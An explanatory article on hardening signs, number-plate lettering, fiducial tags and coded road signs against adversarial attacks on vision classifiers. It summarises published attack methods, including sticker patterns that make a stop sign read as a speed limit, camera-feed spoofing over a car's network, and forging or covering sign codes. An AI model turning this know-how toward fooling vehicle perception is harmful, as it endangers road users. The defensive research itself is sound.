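# Hardening physical objects against adversarial manipulation before deployment

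## The object, the attacker and who moves first

Many machines now sort what a camera or microphone picks up into classes, such as stop signs and speed limit signs, printed 3s and printed 8s, or different spoken commands. The program that does the sorting, called a classifier, is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (its weights) fixed by training on labelled examples. Neural networks sort ordinary inputs very well, but an attacker can usually find a small change to an input that produces a wrong answer, even though people still recognise the input correctly. An input altered on purpose in this way is called an adversarial example.

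Most defences that researchers have proposed change the classifier, but designers can also change the object. The designer of a road sign or typeface chooses its shapes and colours before anyone can tamper with it, and some are harder than others to turn into something else. Hardening, which much of the technical literature calls robustification, means altering an object or signal before its release so that later attacks on it are more likely to fail.

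Adversarial examples predate modern deep networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them back to spam filters in 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the surprising finding that a barely visible change to an image could fool deep image-recognition networks. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. An attacker without access to the target classifier can therefore develop an attack on a substitute.

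The weakness does not seem to be limited to early networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks (a standard type for images) with random weights have adversarial examples at essentially the smallest possible distance from the input. That distance is about the input's length as a vector divided by the square root of the number of values it contains. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is roughly a quarter of one percent of the vector's length, up to a constant factor. With probability at least 0.95, a single step in the direction that changes the output fastest is enough to reach such an example. The theorem does not cover trained networks, such as one that reads signs, but it suggests that training is not the only cause of the weakness.

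### Stickers on a stop sign

Printing and photographing a digital picture would erase a change of one or two grey levels. An attack on a real object must be visible to the camera, work from many angles, and alter only the object, since the attacker does not control the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed how to meet these conditions in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, and their stop sign has become the field's standard example.

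The researchers photographed road signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and added artificial crops and changes of brightness. They then searched for a single pattern that would push the classifier towards "Speed Limit 45" in all of those pictures, with a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. To place the stickers, they first computed a pattern that could cover the whole sign, favouring patterns that changed few places. They then recomputed it inside a few patches where the changes were concentrated. The result was a set of black and white stickers that a passer-by would take for graffiti.

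In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the stickered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The classifier, which was 91% accurate on ordinary test images of US signs, classified it as Speed Limit 45 in all 15 photographs. For the road test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. It classified the stickered sign as Speed Limit 45 in 84.8% of these frames and a clean sign as Stop in all of them. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified a stickered stop sign as Speed Limit 80 in 80% of laboratory images and 87.5% of drive-by frames.

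Those numbers should be read with caution, because Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves, knew every weight in them, and cropped each photograph by hand to match the pictures used in the search. With roughly random crops, the first classifier's rate of "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70%, although 90% of its answers were still wrong. Some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 37% and Stop 31%. Another sticker design, which imitated written graffiti, produced the target label in only two thirds of the laboratory images. The experiment showed that an adversarial example made of a few stickers can still work despite printing, distance and motion, but not that it would make a car on sale drive through the junction.

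### From the drawing board to the classifier

The stickers were added to a finished sign, but a sign goes through several people and machines before a classifier labels it, and an attacker could interfere at each step.

| Stage | What happens to a road sign | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An authority fixes the shape, the symbol and the colours | Alter the design file |
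| Manufacture | A factory prints and cuts the sign, often thousands of times | Tamper with the printer or the materials |
| Placement | A crew puts it on a pole, where it stands for years | Add stickers or paint |
| Capture | A camera photographs it | Shine light on the sign or into the lens |
| Transmission | The image travels to a computer | Alter the recorded data |
| Classification | Software assigns the image to a class | Alter the software or its weights |

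Research on hardening concentrates on two of these openings, the object on its pole and the data on its way to the classifier. A sticker is a patch attack, which changes one or more small regions by any amount and leaves the rest alone. Tampering with the recorded image or sound after capture is an in-transit attack, known in computer security as a man-in-the-middle attack. Attacks that use light fall somewhere between the two. *GhostImage* (2020) used a projector to shine an image of a stop sign into a camera's lens, and an object detector reported a stop sign.

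The wiring in common camera systems allows attacks on images in transit. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), the usual link between an image sensor and the chip that processes its signal carries the pixels without encryption or any check on where they came from. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, attacked a later link, between the camera of a Kia Niro test car and its experimental driver-assistance computer. Without touching the car, their attacker breaks into one of its networked control units and sends the computer a fake strip of the image containing a stop sign, labelled with the right frame number, slightly ahead of the genuine strip. An object detector used in place of the car's own software recognised the stop sign, with less than 10% of the frame altered.

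Redesigning real stop signs would not help against an attacker who can paste his own sign into the video, because he has no need to alter the real one. Hardening is relevant only if the attacker keeps the real sign in the picture and slightly changes its pixels. The usual explanation for such restraint is stealth. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who has access to the video stream but edits only the boxes where a detector has found an object, because that is harder to notice than corrupting the whole frame. Even so, a link that authenticates its data would stop both kinds of attack without any change to the signs. The assumption that an attacker would make only small changes in transit seems at least partly a mathematical convenience.

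Designers cannot manufacture and photograph a new sign for every idea they want to try, so they rely on an acquisition model, which simulates how an object becomes data. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) write this model as *x* = *A*(*w*), where *w* is the look of the object, *x* is the image that reaches the classifier, and *A* is a random mixture of perspective, contrast, blur and noise. The designer can change only *w*. An attacker who intercepts the image in transit changes *x*, and a vandal with a sticker changes *w* after the designer has finished.

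### What the attacker knows and can change

Any claim that an object resists attack needs a threat model, a statement of which attacks the claim covers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Success rates mean little without these details, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across different threat models.

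Attackers' goals differ mainly in whether they require one particular wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 45" (a targeted attack), or any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve. It is less clear what attackers would gain. Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that people may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Peri and Wool describe an attacker with a financial motive, who wants the vehicle to stop safely so that he can rob it.

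The cautious assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues take this from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system and have kept secret only small, easily replaced things such as keys. The principle suits signs well, since anybody can photograph one. The software in a car is less exposed, but Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of it. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that attackers evaded by cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation. An object that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand these cruder attacks, provided that the changes stay within the same limits.

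The attack budget is the largest change the attacker is assumed able to make. It is necessary because an attacker without one could simply replace the stop sign. For recorded images, the budget is usually a cap on the change to each pixel. If 0 is black and 1 is white, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. For stickers, the budget is an area. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) considers patches covering about 5% of the image, within which the attacker can use any colour. Shua, David and Sharif harden traffic signs against either per-pixel changes or patches, and know of no defence that works against both. Carlini and colleagues concede that the per-pixel cap is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as a minimum test because a system that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic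 attacks. A system that passes may still fail against those attacks.

The designer also has a budget. This design budget is the largest change he may make to the object, and it is limited because drivers still have to recognise the sign.

That leaves timing. Shua and colleagues express the order of moves in one formula:

min over *S* and *F* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*( *F*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) ]

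Here *S* is the standard that specifies what each sign looks like, *F* is the classifier, *x* is an image of a sign made to that standard, and *y* is the correct answer. The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker sees the finished sign and classifier and picks the change *δ*, within budget, that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the designer chooses the standard and the classifier to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

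In the formula by itself, a player who sees the other's move before answering can never do worse than one who has to commit in advance. The significant advantage that Frosio and Kautz attribute to whoever moves first comes instead from information. The designer knows what the sign is meant to be, while a defender who tries to clean up an image after the attack has to guess this from a picture the attacker has already altered.

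The advantage also depends on the attacker staying out of the design process. Frosio and Kautz assume he can watch the process but not interfere with it. They call this a very mild constraint, because an object is hardened when it is made. The assumption is plausible for road signs, since an attacker needs a break-in or an accomplice to tamper with a sign before it leaves the factory, but only a minute at the roadside once it is up. Still, someone could corrupt the design file or the printer's colour settings, or a supplier could deliver sheeting that looks different to a camera. NIST lists the equivalent for software, where a supplier slips malicious code into a model. A corrupted standard would be worse than any sticker, because every sign made to it would carry the flaw.

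### A sign with two pixels

A toy example shows what hardening does. Suppose a sign has only two pixels, *p* and *q*, and the classifier computes the score 2*p* − *q*, where a positive score means the right answer. The original design is (0.6, 0.5), so its score is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, well above zero.

Now suppose an attacker can shift each pixel by up to 0.3. He lowers *p*, which has a positive weight, and raises *q*, which has a negative one. The image becomes (0.3, 0.8) and the score drops to −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. No other change within the budget lowers the score further. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. The worst attack moves every pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by the budget times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Here the drop is 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9.

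The designer can use the same rule to raise the score. With a design budget of 0.2 per pixel, he raises *p* and lowers *q*, to (0.8, 0.3). The score goes up by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to 1.3. The worst attack still lowers it by 0.9, which leaves 0.4, so the classifier is right whatever the attacker does within his budget. Because the original sign already scored 0.7, the designer could have used a smaller shift than the attacker's 0.3, and 0.07 per pixel would have been enough.

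The toy example also shows how much the designer's information helps. A defender who receives the attacked image, which scores −0.2, and reinforces whichever class it seems to belong to would push the score down by another 0.6. Sabotaging the design looks even more harmful. If someone moves the design by 0.2 per pixel in the wrong direction, to (0.4, 0.7), the clean sign scores 0.1. It is still classified correctly, so a routine check of new signs would pass it, but a much weaker attack of 0.04 per pixel now succeeds.

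In a real image the sums are far larger. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, a budget of *ε* per pixel can move the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*, so thousands of individually negligible changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the worst attack raised the error rate to 99%. In principle, many small changes to a design can add up in the designer's favour in the same way. But pixel values stop at 0 and 1, a sign maker controls paint rather than pixels, and in a neural network the best direction to move varies between images.

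### Attacks survived and attacks ruled out

The best-known way to strengthen the classifier itself is adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of attacked digits, while an adversarially trained one misread 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, because random changes mostly cancel out, unlike an attacker's. For the same reason, a sign that a machine can read in rain and fog can still be easy to attack.

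Two figures usually describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the particular attacks tried, so it depends heavily on which attacks are chosen. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a defended network with a clean accuracy of 86.36% on small photographs and a robust accuracy of 60.44% under one attack and 48.10% under another. To make such figures comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as *VanillaBench* (2026) describes. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's developers first ran it on more than 50 defended models, they found that most of the published robust accuracies were more than 10 percentage points too high.

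Carlini and colleagues explain that this keeps happening because robustness is "a negative goal". The claim is that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks cannot establish that. Random testing is even weaker evidence. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They say the tests should at least include adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. For a hardened sign, this means computing new stickers against it, since showing that the old ones no longer work is close to worthless as evidence.

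A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes the classification of a given input. The two-pixel sign has one, because the worst attack lowers the score by exactly 0.9 and the hardened design scores 1.3. Nobody has such a simple formula for a deep network, so the proof has to rely on bounds on what the network could output, and these tend to be pessimistic. Frosio and Kautz report clean, attacked and certified errors for a classifier of handwritten digits trained to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel. It got 1.41% of clean digits wrong. Under AutoAttack, with the same budget, the error was 7.06%. The certified error, which is the share of digits that could not be proved to be classified correctly under every attack within the budget, was 9.98%. For the 2.92% of digits that make up the difference, AutoAttack found no successful attack, but the proof could not rule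 one out.

A robustness certificate also has a narrow scope for physical objects. It holds for one image, one maximum perturbation size and one set of model weights. A road sign produces a different image from every angle and in every light, and the next software update may change the weights.

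## Lettering and printed codes built to resist alteration

Designers hardened printed objects against tampering long before anyone fooled a neural network with stickers. They had no classifier to optimise against, so they designed against the changes a forger could plausibly make with a pen, paint or tape. The lettering on German number plates is a good example.

### Number plates and the black pen

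German license plates used to carry DIN 1451, a plain, strictly geometric typeface from the 1930s. Black paint or tape could turn an F into an E by adding a bottom bar, a P into an R by adding a leg, or a 3 into an 8 by closing its left side. The type designer Spiekermann, in *complete forgery*, blames car thieves and terrorists for exploiting this. In the late 1970s the terrorists were the Red Army Faction, and fear of them was part of the reason a new typeface was funded.

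Karlgeorg Hoefer drew FE-Schrift, the typeface used on German number plates, between 1978 and 1980 for West Germany's highway research institute, and the University of Giessen tested it. The name is short for *fälschungserschwerende Schrift*, or "forgery-impeding lettering". Letters in most typefaces share parts, but each letter in FE-Schrift has its own shape, according to the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *FE-Schrift*. A black marker pen can no longer turn a P into an R or a 3 into an 8, according to Devroye's *FE Schrift*, or a C into an O, according to Devroye's *German numberplates font*.

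A forger can add as much black as he likes but can hardly remove any, so the attack budget limits the kind of change rather than the amount. In the old typeface, the black area of one character often lay entirely inside that of another, so adding black was enough to convert it. A general result in coding theory is that if no symbol in a set fits inside another, a reader can detect any number of errors that all go in the same direction. FE-Schrift is designed to have roughly this property. To turn its P into an R, a forger has to cover some black with white as well as add black. The covered area shows, especially at night, because the plate's white background is retroreflective, meaning it sends light straight back towards the headlamps, and ordinary white paint isn't. The converted letter also looks out of proportion.

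All of this helps a police officer more than a camera, because software that looks for the closest character may well accept a misshapen R.

The design brief put legibility for people and machines first and resistance to forgery second, and the two could conflict. Hoefer's first zero had a slash through it, which made it easy to mistake for an 8, so he reduced the slash to a small white cut at the upper right. Devroye calls the typeface "an absolute monstrosity".

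In 1982 the German authorities decided not to use the tamper-resistant lettering on licence plates. They returned to it when plate thefts rose after the fall of the Iron Curtain and Germany was already redesigning its plates. The first cars carried it in 1994, and it became compulsory for new plates in 2000.

There is little evidence that the lettering works. Argentina's institute of industrial technology tested it against Mandatory, the typeface then used on Brazilian plates, and found it harder to alter. Dozens of countries have adopted it or something close to it, but this is weak evidence that it prevents forgery, because they may have chosen it for the embossing machines already in mass production. The lettering also can't stop a thief from moving a genuine plate to another car.

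### Fonts for cheques and forms

Other typefaces of the period look just as odd, but they were designed for machines to read. E-13B, which American banks adopted in the late 1950s, is used for the lopsided digits at the foot of a cheque. A machine magnetises the ink and records a signal as each character passes the reading head. The designers varied the thickness and position of the strokes so that each of the 14 characters would give a distinct signal. OCR-A and OCR-B, both from the 1960s, made characters easier for optical scanners to tell apart. OCR-A suited the crude scanners of its day, while OCR-B looks much more like ordinary type.

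OCR-B and E-13B were designed to withstand accidents such as smudges, worn printers and crooked paper. A designer guarding against accidents needs confusions to be rare only on average, and can accept one weak pair of characters if the accident that confuses them hardly ever happens, but a forger will look for that pair. In OCR-B, for example, one pen stroke turns an F into a passable E. E-13B has some protection because a signature or rubber stamp in ordinary ink barely affects its magnetic signal, but this was meant to let machines read cheques that clerks had stamped, and a forger can buy magnetic ink.

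Researchers have since used an optimiser to design characters for a neural network to read, explicitly accounting for an attacker. It is simpler to get a guarantee by not using letters at all.

### Tags that differ in at least eleven cells

A fiducial marker is an artificial landmark, usually a printed square, that lets software identify an object in a camera image and work out the viewing angle. Robotics laboratories often use AprilTag, a system from the University of Michigan whose tags are grids of black and white cells inside a black border. *AprilTag* (Olson, 2011) describes how software reads a tag. The software searches the image for four-sided shapes that are darker inside than outside and works out the perspective from the corners. It then samples the image at the computed position of each cell and compares the brightness with the known black and white of the border. A grid of 6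 by 6 cells gives 36 bits, which the software checks against a list of valid codes.

The codes resist alteration because of how Olson chose that list. There are about 69 billion ways to fill 36 cells. His program steps through candidate patterns and keeps one only if it differs from every code already on the list in at least a set number of cells, however the tag is rotated. The number of places in which two codes differ is their Hamming distance. *LiDARTag* (2019) gives the example of 1011111 and 1001011, which have a distance of 2. Olson's program also rejects patterns that are too simple, typically those that can be drawn with fewer than ten rectangles, because plain squares and stripes turn up by chance on walls and windows.

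The larger the minimum distance between codes, the fewer codes are available. With 36 cells, Olson's method gives 2,221 codes at a minimum distance of 10 but only 27 at a minimum of 15. A popular compromise has a minimum distance of 11, and *TopoTag* (2019) reports that it has 587 codes.

Any two codes in this family differ in at least 11 cells, so a tag with *k* cells changed is still at least 11 − *k* cells away from every other code. If the reader corrects up to *t* errors, an attacker must change at least 11 − *t* cells to make it accept a wrong code, but only *t* + 1 to stop it from reading the right one.

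| Errors the reader corrects | Fewest changed cells that prevent a correct reading | Fewest changed cells that could produce another tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns always add up to 12. At this distance, a reader can correct at most five errors without ambiguity, and at that setting six well-chosen changes turn one tag into another. If the reader corrects no errors, an attacker must change 11 cells, but a single changed cell or a splash of mud makes the tag unreadable. The designer can choose how to divide the 12 but can't increase it without a larger minimum distance, which requires fewer codes or more cells.

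This arithmetic amounts to a certificate. Because the classifier only counts differences, the certificate is exact for the closest pairs of codes and, unlike a neural network's certificate, covers every tag in the family at once.

Wang and Olson (2016) report in *AprilTag 2* that most users accept no errors when reading tags, and say they know of nobody who accepts more than two. An attacker therefore usually needs between 9 and 11 changes. Users set these limits to prevent false detections, not attacks, because each error a reader accepts makes it more likely to detect tags that aren't there. For a random pattern, Wang and Olson put the chance of a match at 0.00057% when the reader corrects two errors, and the same calculation gives about 0.38% for five. On 421,049 photographs without any tags, their reader, with two errors allowed, made six false detections among 13.6 million candidate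 shapes. The software's current documentation, as reproduced in ROS Index's *apriltag repository*, recommends a newer family for most purposes, with 41 cells and a minimum distance of 12, so an attacker needs one more change.

The guarantee has some gaps. It applies to cells as the camera reads them, so if blur or glare has already spoiled two cells, the attacker has fewer left to change. It is also measured in cells rather than area, and because the reader samples particular points, a dot much smaller than a cell might be enough to flip it at close range. The guarantee also doesn't cover the earlier step of finding the square. Wang and Olson deliberately gave up recovering partly covered borders to gain speed, so a strip of tape across the edge may prevent the reader from detecting a tag.

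The largest gap is that tags are public, so an attacker can print a perfect copy of another tag and stick it over the original instead of altering the original cell by cell. *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* (Li, 2025) considers a self-driving bus that roadside cameras locate by a tag on its roof, and an attacker who drives around with the same tag. Li proposes showing the tag on an electronic screen. When the cameras report two identical tags, the bus switches to a new one and tells them by radio which it is. A quick attacker could copy the new tag too, so the bus and the cameras agree on the exact moment when the tag changes and the cameras take their picture. The proposal, which Li has not tested, abandons a fixed design and relies on a second channel that the attacker can't use. It also needs a power supply, which most road signs lack.

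### Codes hidden in road signs

A stop sign must still look like a stop sign, which leaves little room for a visible grid of cells. Some researchers have tried using the background pattern behind the symbol instead, while others have put a code where people can't see it.

Snyder, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *“Invisible” 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs*, describe a 3M film that is almost transparent to the eye but blocks near-infrared light. Under an infrared lamp, a camera with the right filter sees a black and white barcode across the sign. In 2017 they put up 15 such signs in roadworks on a motorway outside Detroit and drove past at up to 90 km/h. The first version was readable from about 36 metres. An improved version was readable from 95 metres by day and 86 by night, with a spread of about 16 metres either way. They consider 50 metres adequate for city streets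 but would like 150 for motorways.

In one of Snyder and colleagues' layouts, the barcode has 12 blocks of eight bits, six carrying data and six redundant. The reader can repair any three damaged blocks. The arithmetic is the same as for the tags. Valid codes differ in at least seven blocks, so changing four can be enough to produce a wrong message. The redundancy is meant to cope with dirt and passing lorries. Snyder and colleagues propose no protection against forgery, so anyone who knows the format could print a valid barcode with any message.

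Attackers can also make larger changes to a code that people can't see. Stickers on a visible sign have to pass for graffiti, but *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody would notice a change to an infrared code, however large. Designers therefore can't assume that changes to such codes will be small, and error correction alone can't be sufficient.

Sayin and colleagues treat corrected errors as evidence. A code that needed two repairs might be dirty, or someone might have tampered with it. The car raises an alarm with a probability that depends on the number of repairs, and always does so if it can't decode the sign. The probabilities are chosen to minimise a cost that combines missed attacks, wrong readings and false alarms, minus a credit for the number of symbols the attacker had to change. Sayin and colleagues assume the attacker knows the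 rule and responds in the most damaging way. They prove that a best rule exists and show how to compute a cautious version of it efficiently. This guarantees the lowest worst-case cost within their model, but not that the car reads the sign correctly. The model also treats natural errors as independent, although a splash of mud or a leaning branch spoils neighbouring symbols together.

### Encrypted patches

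Karaaslan, Zakaria and colleagues (2022), in *Encrypted Transfer of Traffic Sign Information for Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, tie the hidden code to the face of the sign. They encrypt a hash, a short string computed from a message so that nobody can feasibly recover the message from it. They then turn the encrypted hash into a pattern and put it on the sign as a patch visible only in ultraviolet light. A camera in the car reads the patch while the ordinary software reads the sign. If someone has altered the sign so that the two readings disagree, the system warns the driver to take over or signals a self-driving car to do something safe.

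The stop sign with stickers would fail this check because Eykholt and colleagues' classifier would still report Speed Limit 45, while the patch would belong to a stop sign. The attack would produce an alarm instead of a wrong answer. This is much safer at a junction, but anyone with a few stickers could trigger alarms, much as one changed cell disables a strict tag reader.

It is hard to say how well the patches work, because the study's abstract gives no figures for reading distance or the share of altered signs caught. Karaaslan also has a commercial interest. Inknowvation's *On-board Smart Vision System to Support Vehicle-to-Infrastructure (V2I) Communication* lists him as principal investigator on about $900,000 of US transport department awards to Connected Wise, a company that markets coded signs. Diaz (2024) promises reliable reading in extreme conditions and operating costs 95% below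 those of wireless systems in the company's slides, *Vision Based Communication for V2X Applications*, but gives no measurements for either.

Security depends on who can make a valid patch. Hash functions are public, so anyone can compute a plain hash of "speed limit 80". Including a secret key in the calculation would prevent this, but if every car needs the same key to check signs, someone could extract it by dismantling one car. A digital signature avoids this problem because the road authority signs the message with a private key that never leaves its office, and cars check the signature with a public key, which can't produce new ones. Encryption with a public key is not a substitute for a signature. The patent *System and cryptographic hardening method for traffic signal verification* includes a version in which a transmitter at the sign sends an identification number encrypted with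 a public key. This hides the number from eavesdroppers, but anyone who has the public key and knows a valid number could send the same thing.

Signatures are also large. A common type takes 512 bits, whereas the 3M layout with 12 blocks holds 48 bits of data. Fitting both into the same area, with the same share of redundancy, would take nearly 12 times as many cells, each less than a third as wide. If reading distance shrinks in proportion, it would fall from 90 metres to about 26, which a car at 90 km/h covers in roughly one second. The alternative is a short code that the car looks up, as in the patent *On-Board Machine Vision Device for Activating Vehicular Messages from Traffic Signs* (2020), where a database links each code to a message. A made-up code would usually fail because it isn't in the database, but the car has to carry or reach an up-to-date copy of that database.

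### Copied, moved and covered signs

A signature proves that the road authority wrote the message, which stops a forger from inventing a sign or altering the message on a genuine one. It does not authenticate the piece of metal that carries the message. Someone can photograph a signed patch in ultraviolet light and print a copy that passes the check, because the copy reproduces every bit of the original. Special inks only make copying harder, as does the reflective background of a number plate.

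Moving a real sign is even simpler. An 80 km/h sign carried from a country road to a school still has a valid signature. The signed message could include the sign's location, and Snyder and colleagues list precise GPS coordinates among the things their barcode could hold. A car could then reject a sign that is a kilometre out of place, but it could not easily reject one moved a few metres from the slip road to the main carriageway, or one turned to face different traffic. Signs at roadworks, like the ones in the Detroit test, also move for good reasons, and each would need a new code every time.

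An attacker can cover any code, so a car's designers must decide beforehand how it handles a sign with no readable code. If the car rejects the sign, a piece of tape over the code is enough to disable the sign. If the car falls back on the sign's visible face, an attacker can cover the code, add adversarial stickers, and only have to fool the ordinary classifier. While most signs still have no code, cars will have to accept signs without one, unless they have a map showing which signs should have codes.

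## Objects redesigned so that neural networks recognise them more easily

A hidden code only helps cars that have the camera and software to read it. A designer who can't change the cars can still look for patterns that their existing neural networks recognise easily. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) did this with the same methods that attackers use. One of their examples is a drone that has to find its landing pad. They computed the pad's pattern from the network rather than guessing from human eyesight that a colour such as bright yellow would work, because neural networks often rely on other features.

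### An attack run backwards

An attacker looks for the change *δ* to an image *x* that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. Salman and colleagues look for the change that makes it as small as possible:

attack: choose *δ* to maximise *L*( *F*(*x* + *δ*), *y* )

design: choose *δ* to minimise *L*( *F*(*x* + *δ*), *y* )

An attacker trying to fool a network and a designer trying to make an object easier to recognise can both use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, and the designer reverses the sign of that step in the code to lower it. The designer can easily improve recognition this way because of the same sensitivity that makes networks easy to fool.

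If the designer controlled every pixel, he could simply write the answer into the image. In practice he controls part of an object, while the background, the weather and the camera are out of his hands. The simpler of the two methods produces a printed patch for one class of object, such as tigers:

1. Start with a square of random colours.
2. Take a batch of training photographs of tigers and paste the square into each one at a random position, size and angle.
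3. Run the photographs through the network and compute the loss.
4. Move every colour value in the square a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat with new photographs and new placements until the loss stops falling.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Placing the patch at random is a crude model of image acquisition. Like the varied photographs that Eykholt and colleagues used for their stickers, it is meant to produce a pattern that works from many viewpoints. Salman and colleagues would have preferred to paste the patch onto the tiger itself, but most image datasets don't record where the object is.

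The second method designs a texture for the whole surface of an object. It needs a 3D computer model of the object and a set of background pictures. In each round, a renderer draws the object with the current texture, in a random position over a random background, and the network classifies the result. The renderer doesn't supply a gradient, so the designer can't tell directly how changing one point of the texture would affect the loss. Salman and colleagues therefore render the object a second time with a texture whose colours encode coordinates, so that each pixel shows which point of the texture is visible there. They compute the loss from the realistic picture, but the gradient as if each pixel were a copy of its texture point. This ignores lighting, but it is accurate enough to improve the texture.

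The finished designs look like splashes of bright paint, and the only limit on them is the area they cover. Such designs may be fine for a landing pad, but a road authority could hardly use them on its stop signs.

### Fog, blur and toy cars

Salman and colleagues tested the patches on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3%. This is presumably a relative gain, because the network they name, ResNet-50, already gets about 76% of these photographs right. Accuracy with the patch would then be about 96%.

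They also damaged the patched pictures in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The patch raised accuracy on these pictures by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although it had been designed without any of this damage. Larger patches raised accuracy more.

QR codes are an obvious alternative, since they also add a machine-readable label. Salman and colleagues made one for each class, pasted it into the images and applied the same damage. A standard QR reader did far worse than the network did with its patches. However, the small patch size puts QR codes at a disadvantage. A patch covering 5% of a 224-pixel picture is about 50 pixels wide, and the smallest QR code has 21 cells on a side, so each cell would be little more than two pixels wide and slight blur would merge them. A marker with a few large cells, such as an AprilTag, might have done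 better. Salman and colleagues also gave each class a fixed patch of random noise and trained a network to use it. That network did worse under every kind of damage, even though this approach allowed the network itself to change.

To test the textures, Salman and colleagues placed a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck in a simulated city. They photographed each vehicle in five locations, from 1,000 camera positions per location. The paper's text describes the simulated weather as snow and fog, but its charts and appendix list fog and dust. The network generally recognised the optimised vehicles more often than the originals, in clear weather and in bad. They also tested a white jet, in case the original was too dark to see, but the network recognised it less often than the original. The one exception to the overall pattern was the container ship. According to *Unadversarial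 examples*, a Microsoft blog post by the research team, the network recognised the ordinary ship slightly more often in light fog and dust, and the optimised ship did better only as conditions got worse.

The landing pad was also simulated. A network estimated the pad's position from a camera pointing straight down, and a controller steered the drone towards it, correcting its course as new pictures came in. In clear weather the drone always landed correctly on either pad. In fog it landed correctly every time on the optimised pad and 60% of the time on the standard one. In heavier fog it landed correctly over 70% of the time on the optimised pad and never on the standard one.

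In the only physical test, which was small, Salman and colleagues printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to four objects and photographed each object from 18 positions, with and without the patch. The number of photographs recognised correctly rose from 4 to 15 for a toy racing car, from 4 to 8 for an eggnog container, from 7 to 10 for a coffee pot and from 12 to 15 for a toy plane. The total rose from 27 of 72 without patches to 48 of 72 with them. Microsoft reports smaller gains than the paper for the two toys, from 46% to 96% for the car and from 67% to 78% for the plane, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

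### Why a good average can hide a bad worst case

Salman and colleagues call these objects robust, meaning robust to weather, blur, noise and unusual angles. They didn't compute an attack against any patched object, so they report no robust accuracy, and they offer no certificate.

The closest thing to an attack is an experiment in the 2021 conference version of Salman and colleagues' *Unadversarial Examples*, which pasted patches for the wrong class onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The network chose the photograph's class 60.3% of the time and the patch's class 31.2% of the time. When the two matched, it was right 98.93% of the time. Salman and colleagues find this reassuring because the network doesn't ignore the object. It is rather worrying for security, though, because the patches were designed to support a correct answer and still changed the answer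 to their own class in almost a third of cases. If a road authority published a helpful patch for "Speed Limit 80", a vandal could print it and stick it on a stop sign without computing anything.

Their method also minimises the average loss over random placements and poses, whereas hardening requires a low loss under the worst attack. The difference doesn't matter for the two-pixel sign discussed earlier, because the worst attack lowers its score by the same amount whatever the design, so any gain in the clean score raises the score under attack equally.

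How much an attacker can lower a neural network's score for an object depends on the object's design. Suppose one design scores 1.0 on clean images, and the worst attack lowers that by 0.6, to 0.4. Another design scores 1.5, but the network is more sensitive to changes in its image, so the worst attack lowers its score by 1.8, to −0.3. The second design does better on clean images but worse under attack, and tests with random noise probably wouldn't reveal this.

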